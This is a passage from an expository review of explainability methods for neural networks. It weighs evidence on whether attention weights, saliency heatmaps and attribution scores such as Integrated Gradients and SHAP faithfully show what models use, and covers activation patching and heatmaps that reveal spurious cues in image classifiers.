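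"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. It measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. Across the tasks, the attention ranking's average agreement with the gradient ranking ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and its average agreement with the leave-one-out ranking ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with the gradient ranking was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

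That difference suggests a cause of the problem, which Jain and Wallace offer as a hypothesis. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about the words around it. The attention weight applies to that whole vector, but the plot shows it on "waste" alone.

They also accept that gradients are not a gold standard, and that many irrelevant words can add noise to a ranking. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between the other two measures, which agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either on all but one task. Low agreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Chaszczewicz reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation among a range of attribution methods.

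Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs, rather than the original words, by importance. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten categories. To erase an input, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others, as in the three-word example.

Erasing the input with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. These results support attention plots, but erasing the top input left the model's decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

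Serrano and Smith then erased inputs from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed, which should take few erasures if the ranking is good. They ranked inputs by attention weight and also by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, which would be 0.1, 3.0 and −2.0 in the three-word example. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Many recurrent models kept their decision until a large part of the text was erased, even when the attention layer covered hundreds of words. Models without this mixing changed their decision after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

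### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also argue that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. One of their models put a high weight on "waste" in a film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. In their view, if the first plot explains the prediction, the second explains it equally well, and the two can't both be right.

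They searched for such alternatives systematically, keeping the rest of the trained network fixed and allowing a text classifier's prediction to change by at most 0.01. For many texts, the weights they found were almost as different from the originals as the measure of difference allows. Randomly shuffling the weights also often had little effect on the prediction. But for patients the model had identified as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction. The researchers suspect that a few telltale words determine the prediction in those cases.

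Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on correlation convincing but rejected this argument. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and the parts that compute them are trained together with the parts that use them. Jain and Wallace inserted weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any working model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a plot can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, so a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

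In the full text of the Sandra example, given in Chaszczewicz, John travelled to the garden too. The search moved the weight from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's, and the model's answer hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised by alternatives like this, which pick out another copy of the right word. But someone who wants to know whether the model connected Sandra with the garden needs to know which copy it used.

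Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent network. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. On two collections of news texts, this barely reduced performance (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one, where 1 is perfect), so the learned weights could explain little of the model's performance there. Performance fell more on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

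Their second test repeats the training from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were stable for short film reviews but differed widely between ordinary training runs for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights less remarkable for those patients.

In the third test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that treats each word in isolation. If the weights from the recurrent network pick out informative words, they should help the simpler one. The fourth test trains a complete rival network, which learns to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

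loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

The setting λ determines how strongly the training favours different weights. The rivals' weights then went through the third test too.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
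| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. But the test measures only whether the weights mark words informative about the label. A well-chosen list of keywords might also pass, without describing how the recurrent network reached any prediction.

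Wiegreffe and Pinter take the rivals' poor results as evidence that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training that a rival can't easily imitate. The results can also be read less favourably, because rival networks existed for all four tasks. On long film reviews, one scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with an average difference in attention weights of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. A network can therefore classify reviews as well as the original while its attention plot is a bad guide to the informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

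Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an "explanation". If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, the existence of alternatives doesn't count against it, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that studies of people would be needed to settle the matter. The second premise is the stronger claim that the plot is faithful to this trained model, and the evidence for that was weak in networks that mix information between words before the attention layer.

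Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the use of attention to find out which input words mattered. Feature attribution methods are designed for this purpose, and most follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe only one step in the middle. Computing a gradient takes only one line of code, so convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention.

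Bastings and Filippova (2020) acknowledge that attribution methods also have faults, and they consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate research topic. They warn that the debate over whether attention explains predictions had mostly concerned small recurrent classifiers, where attention may not matter much. Attention matters more in translation, where a model gets much worse if its attention weights are all made equal. But they cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which attribution methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

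### What changes in transformers

The classifiers in this debate had one or two attention layers, but a transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of attention weights for every text. Someone who looks through them for a plot that makes sense will probably find one, whatever the others show. Averaging the heads avoids this choice but treats them all as equally influential. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, mostly use transformers too. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between the weight a head put on an image and the head's importance to the answer.

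Every layer mixes information between positions, which causes the same problem as in recurrent networks. Suppose that in the first layer, position A takes 0.1 of its input from its own word and 0.9 from B's, while position B takes all of its input from its own word. In the second layer, the position that produces the answer takes 0.8 of its input from position A and 0.2 from position B. The answer then gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of its mixture from word A and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 from word B, but a plot of the second layer would still highlight A.

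An image token can lose its connection with its place in the picture in the same way. *Where To Look?* (2026) damaged images and traced the effects through several vision-language models. The image tokens that strongly influenced the answer were often away from the object in the question.

Transformers also put large weights on tokens that carry almost no content, known as attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of widely used language models. In many models, this token only marks the start of the text. A head's weights have to add up to one, even when the head has little to contribute. If most of the weight goes to a sink with a very small value, like the first word in the three-word example, the head has almost no effect.

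Researchers disagree about whether sinks do nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the values of sink tokens point against those of other tokens, and argue that sinks suppress weak information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work holding that sinks encode global information that shapes the output. None of these accounts supports the usual reading of the plot, that the start marker is the most important word in the text.

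Sinks also appear in images, often on background patches. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that these patches have high attention weights but unusually small values. In one example, removing them shifted about 95% of the freed weight to sink tokens in the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the same shift in several models, with nearly unchanged answers. The brightest patch on an attention map can therefore be removed with little effect on the model's answer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps for vision transformers as qualitative only.

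### Combining attention across layers

Attention rollout addresses the mixing problem by multiplying the weights of successive layers, as in the calculation for words A and B. It usually averages the heads' weights first and adds a share for the information that skips each attention layer unchanged. This traces the mixture back to the input, so rollout would correctly highlight word B.

Attention rollout uses only attention weights, so a word with a large weight looks important even if its value vector is tiny. Rollout also produces the same map whichever answer the user wants to explain. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) therefore multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen output token, drops the negative results and then combines the layers. The paper claims that the resulting maps are more selective and faithful than rollout maps.

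Some independent evidence favours combining attention with gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout, for example, matched Grad-CAM in one of the breast MRI deletion tests. These methods are closer to feature attribution than to a plot of raw attention weights, because the gradients account for the effect on the output.

### Tests on large language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four ways of ranking tokens in four language models of about seven or eight billion parameters. They set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They left sinks in place because removing them would have distorted the comparison. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying the weights by the size of the values helped, and also including the values' direction gave the best results with every model. The test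 somewhat favours the researchers' own measure, because it removes the same values that their formula uses, but it is still good evidence that the weights alone leave out something important.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention with gradients on seven language models. They kept the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens in each text, deleted the rest, and checked whether more of the prediction survived than when they kept random tokens. On short film reviews, attention did better than gradients for all seven models. The attention highlights beat between 45% and 68% of the random selections, depending on the model, and the gradient highlights beat between 41% and 56%. In one review, attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive", while the gradient highlighted "a" and "movie".

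This weakens the advice to always use an attribution method to measure input importance, at least for plain gradients. But random highlights would score 50%, so attention was not much better than chance for several of these models. The result also depended on the test. When Llama-3.2 judged how two sentences were related, its attention highlights beat 86.4% of random selections when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unhighlighted words, but 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figure was about 77% in both tests, which is stronger evidence that its highlights were faithful.

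Attention weights may also look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was instructed not to use a certain word. Among the prompts where the word was hardest to avoid, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads could hide a few heads that behaved differently, but a reader who saw only the averaged plot would have had no warning that the model would use the word.

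### Tests on vision-language models

The strongest result in favour of attention comes from *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), which describes a vision-language system with a component for finding relevant parts of an image. The system answered 83.8% of questions correctly on a visual test. Masking random regions reduced this to 77.7%, while masking the same number of highest-attention regions reduced it to 36.5%. The attention map therefore identified places that the answers depended on, but it came from a component built to find them, so the result doesn't carry over to an arbitrary head in another model.

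*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that a sharply focused attention map is a sign of a reliable answer. Across 3,090 examples from three families of models, the correlation between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct was 0.001. Masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. The models therefore needed information from those patches, but a sharp map didn't mean they had used it correctly.

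*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports similar results for models from the same three families, so it adds little independent confirmation. A program trained to predict whether answers were correct from 11 features of the attention weights was right 52% to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. A more complex program, trained for one type of model, reached 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the weights contain some information about reliability.

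An attention map could accurately show what a model used to reach a wrong answer, so a near-zero correlation with correctness does not make the map unfaithful. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found cases where the map highlighted the right part of the picture but the text described that part wrongly, so a viewer who checked only the location would have approved the answer.

### A human study of "attention" explanations

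Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will be right. The explanations they called "attention based" were CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad, and their classifier was VGG-16, which has no attention layers. Their results therefore concern the heatmaps discussed in the earlier sections and can't settle the debate about attention weights.

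Akula and Zhu randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision to nine groups. Everyone saw photographs of birds with the model's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw other types of explanation, and one saw no explanation. Participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu measured how often participants correctly expected the model to succeed and how often they correctly expected it to fail, so someone who trusted every prediction would not have scored well.

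None of the heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Two of the alternatives did significantly better than the heatmaps. One names concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes, and the other describes what change to the image would have produced a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 and that of the other explanations at 6.1 to 7.4.

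In another experiment, people compared three networks of different quality on images that all three had classified correctly. Compared with no explanation, the heatmaps again didn't help them tell which network was more reliable. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Each of the nine groups had only about 20 people, and Akula and Zhu don't publish the trust scores, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

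## Why a highlighted region is not yet a cause

Even when a heatmap shows the scores accurately and the model's output depends on the highlighted region, a reader can still be wrong about why the model produced that output. The third premise, that what the model used explains its output, combines several claims that need different evidence.

*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of a stop sign that a model classifies correctly. RISE, the method behind the first heatmap, hides different parts of the photograph and reruns the model. A part scores high if the model's answer tends to stay the same whenever that part is visible. The map highlights the area around the word "STOP", and a viewer might make any of four claims about that area:

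1. It scored high.
2. Changing it would change the output.
3. A particular property of it mattered, such as its colour, shape or texture.
4. The model computed its answer in a particular way, for example by finding a red area and then checking for eight corners.

A heatmap shows only that the region scored high. So far, "used" has meant that the output depends on a region. Knowing that it does is not enough to predict how a given change to the region would affect the output.

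Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a causal effect as the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature from outside. They say that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, measure associations instead, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. That claim is too strong for questions about the model as a program, because a gradient is the exact effect of a tiny change to its input. The warning matters more for features of the world. Repainting a real stop sign, for example, would change thousands of pixels together, along with their contrast with the sky, and no single pixel's gradient describes that combined change.

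### Equal scores, different behaviour

A few small models show that a correct score may reveal little about the effect of a change. All the scores come from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0. The first two models take a single pixel with brightness x, which runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel in the photograph is white. Because the method is complete and there is only one pixel, its score equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

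| Brightness x | f = 4x(1 − x) | f = 5x − 3x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the photograph) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| **Attribution score** | **0** | **+2** |
| **Slope at x = 1** | **−4** | **−1** |

In the model 4x(1 − x), where x is the pixel's brightness, the pixel scores 0 at x = 1, so it looks the same on a heatmap as a pixel that has no effect on the output. But halving its brightness would raise the output from 0 to 1, the model's maximum.

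In the model 5x − 3x², a white pixel (x = 1) scores +2 because turning it completely black (x = 0) would lower the output by 2. A reader would probably take the score to mean that more brightness is more evidence for the class, yet darkening the pixel slightly raises the output. The score is correct for the full change from white to black, but the reader wanted to know about a smaller change.

A score can also hide how two pixels work together. In the next three models, both pixels are white and the output is 1.

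| Model | Scores | Output after removing one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The product needs both pixels, as a classifier might need to detect both wheels and handlebars to output "bicycle". In the sum, each pixel contributes half the output regardless of the other pixel's value. In the last model, either pixel alone is enough. All three heatmaps are identical, and SHAP with the same baseline gives the same scores.

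Occlusion does distinguish these models, giving each pixel a score of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. But a reader could wrongly conclude from the zeros that the last model ignores both pixels, when removing the two together would lower its output from 1 to 0.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such examples are unavoidable for a large family of methods. Their theorem is about using a model's attribution scores for an input to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near that input, such as whether slightly brightening a certain pixel would raise the class score.

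Any rule for turning scores into answers has two success rates. Sensitivity is how often it answers yes when yes is correct, and specificity is how often it answers no when no is correct. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Always answering yes gives 1 and 0. Guessing without looking at the scores therefore always gives a total of 1. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, the theorem states that no rule can guarantee more:

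worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

Here "worst-case" means the lowest rate for any model in the class considered. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's score comes from its own function. The class of models must also be moderately rich, meaning that it includes functions that can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

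The proof uses two models that have the same scores but require opposite answers. The models 5x − 3x² and 2x both give a white pixel a score of +2, but brightening the pixel lowers the output of the first and raises the output of the second. (White is x = 1, but both functions continue beyond that.) A rule that receives only the score +2 has to treat both models alike. If it answers with probability p that brightening raises the output, its sensitivity is p for 2x and its specificity is 1 − p for 5x − 3x², so the two add up to 1.

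The general proof constructs such pairs by starting with two functions that behave in opposite ways near the photograph, in whatever respect the question concerns. It then changes their values farther from the photograph until each function differs from its baseline by the same amount. Linearity extends the argument from one pixel to many. The same reasoning applies to questions about whether a model ignores a feature and about recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision.

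The theorem shows that an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity can fail at a task people want it for. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

The result is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the networks that engineers train resemble the pairs in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well attribution scores predicted the behaviour of trained networks. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing, which suggests that the problem also occurs in ordinary networks. However, the features in the image tests were single pixels, and most readers of heatmaps care about regions. Scores that are useless for predicting the effect of one pixel could still be informative about a larger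 region, such as a paw.

Bilodeau and colleagues published the theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. It doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or attention weights. Grad-CAM removes negative values, and the remaining values don't add up to a difference between two outputs. Attention weights add up to one whatever the output is. Falling outside the theorem is not evidence that a method is reliable, as the errors in both types of map show.

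Plain gradients are also outside it, and they do predict the effect of very small changes. The slope of −1 correctly predicts that slightly darkening the pixel raises the output of 5x − 3x², but not that turning it black reduces the output to zero. Complete methods can also make accurate predictions. In a model that adds up one function per pixel, a pixel's Integrated Gradients score is exactly how much the output would fall if that pixel returned to its baseline value. Both kinds of score are useful when the reader's question matches what the formula measures.

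### Changing the input and rerunning the model

The direct way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. Patterns in existing outputs are a poor substitute because features tend to vary together. Rudin describes a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the available data. A simple model could therefore use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that a model imitating it can't show whether it does.

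Repeated queries avoid this by changing one feature while keeping the others fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then evaluating the model on many altered versions of the input. This can take a lot of computation. If each pixel needed 2,000 evaluations, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would need about 100 million. Dividing the photograph into 196 patches and testing each patch instead would reduce the number to about 400,000. Testing only one region would take far fewer, and a heatmap can help to choose that region.

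The harder problem, which weakens deletion tests, is that an altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the common causes of attribution failure. A black patch over the rim of a stop sign removes the red but also adds a dark shape with sharp edges, and the model responds to both changes.

Filling the gap with something realistic seems the obvious remedy, but it changes the question. Suppose that in all the training images, two patches are either both white or both black, equally often. The model's output is simply the brightness of patch 1, so it ignores patch 2. In the image to be explained, both patches are white. SHAP has to decide what to put in a hidden patch, and its scores depend on that decision:

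| How SHAP fills a hidden patch | Score of patch 1 | Score of patch 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the training data, ignoring the visible patch | 0.5 | 0 |
| From the training data, matching the visible patch | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Filling in the hidden patch without regard to the visible one gives the right answer about the model, since only patch 1 has any effect. But it runs the model on images with one white and one black patch, which never occur. Matching the hidden patch to the visible one uses only realistic images, but it gives half the credit to the irrelevant patch 2, because patch 2 reveals the colour of patch 1. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two methods agree only when features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are.

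An experimenter must therefore choose between unnatural inputs and scores that mix the model's behaviour with properties of the data. Unnatural inputs are usually better for supporting a claim about what the model would do, provided that several different replacements give similar results. If black, grey and blurred versions of the rim all lower the score for "stop sign", the drop is unlikely to come from the black paint.

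Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two disagreeing attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on the properties one wants. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. By contrast, when an experimenter specifies exactly which pixels change and to what values, the model's new output is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method.

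### Removing regions and retraining

Another response to unnatural inputs is to train a network on them. In remove-and-retrain tests, the experimenter computes a heatmap for every training and test image, deletes the highest-scoring part of each image, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because these images also contain blank areas, a fall in the new network's accuracy is more likely to come from the missing information than from the blank areas themselves.

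But after retraining, the test measures a different network. Suppose the original network recognised stop signs by their red rim and never used the lettering. After the experimenter deletes the rims, the new network can learn to recognise the word "STOP" and do just as well. The unchanged accuracy shows that the task can be done without the rim, but the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the original network had not relied on it. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer, because an eight-sided hole strongly suggests a stop sign. And since the method needs a full training run for every variation, it is suited to comparing attribution methods over a whole dataset and can't be used to check the heatmap for a single photograph.

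The website of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a variation that recomputes the explanation after each round of removal and retraining. If the ranking of the remaining features shifts a lot, redundant or weakly relevant features have replaced the deleted ones. DFKI treats a large shift as evidence against the attribution method. But the method could equally be giving a correct description of new networks that use different features, as happens when the lettering replaces the rim.

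Redundant features are also the subject of an impossibility result from 2026. DrakeCaraker, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claims that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful to each trained model.
- It stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It decides, for every pair of features, which is more important.

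The third property is called "complete" in this work, but it is unrelated to whether scores add up to an output.

If features A and B carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on A, and another run an equally good model that relies more on B. A ranking that places A above B for both models is unfaithful to one of them. A ranking that follows each model changes with retraining, and one that ties A and B leaves their order undecided. DrakeCaraker favours ties, and proposes averaging the scores over many retrained models so that interchangeable features score equally.

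A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the theorem. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its public repository describes it as a submission to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The theorem is simple enough to check by hand, so the lack of review matters more for the claims about how often the problem occurs. In one of the repository's experiments, 50 retrained models for a breast cancer dataset produced 24 different lists of the three most important features. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability. These experiments used tables of measurements. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too, so the result probably applies to fine detail in saliency maps, but it is less clear how often whole regions of a photograph are interchangeable.

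Despite this instability, a heatmap that highlights the rim may be entirely faithful to a network that happened to learn the rim. But a reader can't conclude from it that a network must use the rim to recognise stop signs, since a retrained version may rely on the lettering instead.

### The same place for different reasons

Even if careful queries establish that changing a region changes the output, they don't show which property of the region mattered. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical for the same image of a dog. If the location of the highlight were the reason for the husky classification, it would be just as good a reason to classify the dog as a flute.

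Both maps may nevertheless be correct. The scores for "husky" and "flute" can depend on the same pixels if the network uses them to compute both. Even if the flute score is very low, rescaling can give its map the same bright colours. Subtracting one set of contributions from the other before rescaling doesn't necessarily help. If two cells contributed 6 and 3 to the husky score and 0.6 and 0.3 to the flute score, the differences are 5.4 and 2.7. After rescaling, a map of those differences looks exactly like the other two. It shows that these cells contributed more to the husky score than to the flute score, but it adds no information about whether the ears or the fur pattern was responsible.

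Rudin criticises researchers for showing maps only for the correct class, which hides cases like this. She argues that such cases would be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and that the maps could be identical for all classes even if the model were always wrong. Her single example doesn't show how common the problem is, and many maps do differ between classes, as those for "boxer" and "tiger cat" did. But even those maps differ only in where the colour falls. Rudin grants that a map can help find which part of an image a classifier leaves out. This is a fair defence of heatmaps for some purposes, because to rule out a region one needs to know only that it had no influence, without asking which property mattered.

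For the stop-sign photograph, the RISE map marks the area around the lettering but gives no information about colour. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* proposes MC-RISE, which produces a separate sensitivity map for each of several colours. These maps indicate that red near the edge of the sign contributed strongly to the classification and that other colours contributed less. A reader who had guessed from the RISE map that the lettering was decisive would have had reason to reconsider. The method's developers chose this example to introduce their work, so it is more useful as an illustration of the distinction between a region and its properties than as a measure of how well MC-RISE works.

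Each of the other properties needs a separate edit. To test for shape, an experimenter could round off the sign's corners and leave the red and the lettering alone. To test for texture, she could smooth the surface and keep its average colour. Painting the whole region black changes all these properties at once, so a deletion test can show that the region matters but not which of them is responsible.

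Establishing a cause also takes more than one edited picture. If turning the stop sign blue lowers the score and rounding its corners does too, the model may add up evidence from colour and shape, or it may need both together. To find out, the experimenter has to make both changes in one picture and compare the result with each change alone. Turning red into blue also usually alters brightness and contrast, and blue stop signs are rare in training photographs, so the problem of unnatural inputs arises again.

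### How the model computed its answer

A claim about the model's internal steps needs a different kind of evidence. Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the property that two models with the same output for every input receive the same attribution scores. Integrated Gradients has this property because its formula contains only the input, the baseline and the gradients of the output. People usually count this as a virtue, but it also prevents the scores from showing which of two computations a model performs when both give the same outputs.

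For example, one network might multiply x₁ by x₂ directly. Another might first compute the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, and then the output

(s² − d²) / 4

This also equals x₁ × x₂, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Their Integrated Gradients maps are also identical, as are the results of every occlusion and repeated query. No experiment that changes only the input and records only the output can distinguish them.

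Intervening on a network's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to its output, can show which of them affect that output. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and lets the network finish the calculation. If the output moves towards that of the other run, the activation carries some of the difference between the two inputs. In the second network, the input (1, 1) gives s = 2 and d = 0, and the input (1, 0) gives s = 1 and d = 1.

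| Sum s | Difference d | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, from (1, 1) | 0, from (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2, from (1, 1) | 1, from (1, 0) | 0.75 |
| 1, from (1, 0) | 0, from (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| 1, from (1, 0) | 1, from (1, 0) | 0 |

Replacing the sum accounts for 0.75 of the change in the output, and replacing the difference accounts for 0.25. The network that multiplies directly has no sum or difference to replace, so the experiment supports a claim about how this particular network reaches its answer, which no heatmap of the input could support.

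Patching also has difficulties. If each pixel can only be black or white, no input produces s = 2 together with d = 1, so the patched network is in a state that never occurs in normal use, much as a photograph with a black square in it never occurs in the training data. In a real network, the experimenter must also choose which of a huge number of activations to replace, and a part may seem unimportant only because a duplicate does the same job.

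The results can also vary from one training run to the next. DrakeCaraker reports using activation patching to rank the importance of internal components in 10 small transformers, trained independently on the same collection of simple stories. The rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54, and each of the four attention heads in the first layer was ranked most important in at least one network. Averaging the scores of the heads within each layer raised the agreement to 0.98, but the averages no longer showed which head mattered. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an existing language model, the agreement was 0.993. A plausible reason is that these versions shared most of their training, so the heads already had settled roles.

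These figures have had no more review than the rest of the repository. If they are correct, an engineer can use patching to explain a particular network, but would have to repeat the experiment after training a new one from scratch.

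## Whether heatmaps reveal reliance on spurious cues

A heatmap can be useful without explaining how a model computes its answers. If a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, an engineer who finds this out knows not to deploy it, even without knowing whether the network responds to the marker's shape or its brightness. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal the problem, because the marker usually predicts the diagnosis in the test images too. Exposing models that are right for the wrong reason is therefore the strongest practical case for the fourth premise, that a reader who sees what a model used can judge whether to trust it.

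### Three successes and the evidence behind them

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Its mistakes fitted this explanation, since it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%.

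The maps alone would have been weak evidence, because a network might use the face region to detect a surgical mask or cap. The pattern of mistakes linked the highlighted faces to gender. The improvement after retraining isn't conclusive, since the added photographs may also have differed in clothing or setting. Editing only the face in a photograph would have been a more direct test.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited their images in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used LRP to compare a deep network with an older type of classifier, which applies a linear rule to summaries of local edge patterns. The two recognised horses almost equally well (81.6 and 80.5 on a 100-point scale). The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright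 mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the widely used image collection had such a mark, and the collection's creators had not noticed.

When the researchers removed the mark from a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse, but the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified the car as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they changed the suspected cue and little else.

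DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained their own networks as several recent papers had described. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

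The researchers used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm and the shoulders. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

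That loss was consistent with reliance on spurious cues but didn't identify them, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised them more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

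They also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs but often added or removed side markers too. This confirmed without a heatmap that the markers distinguished the two sources.

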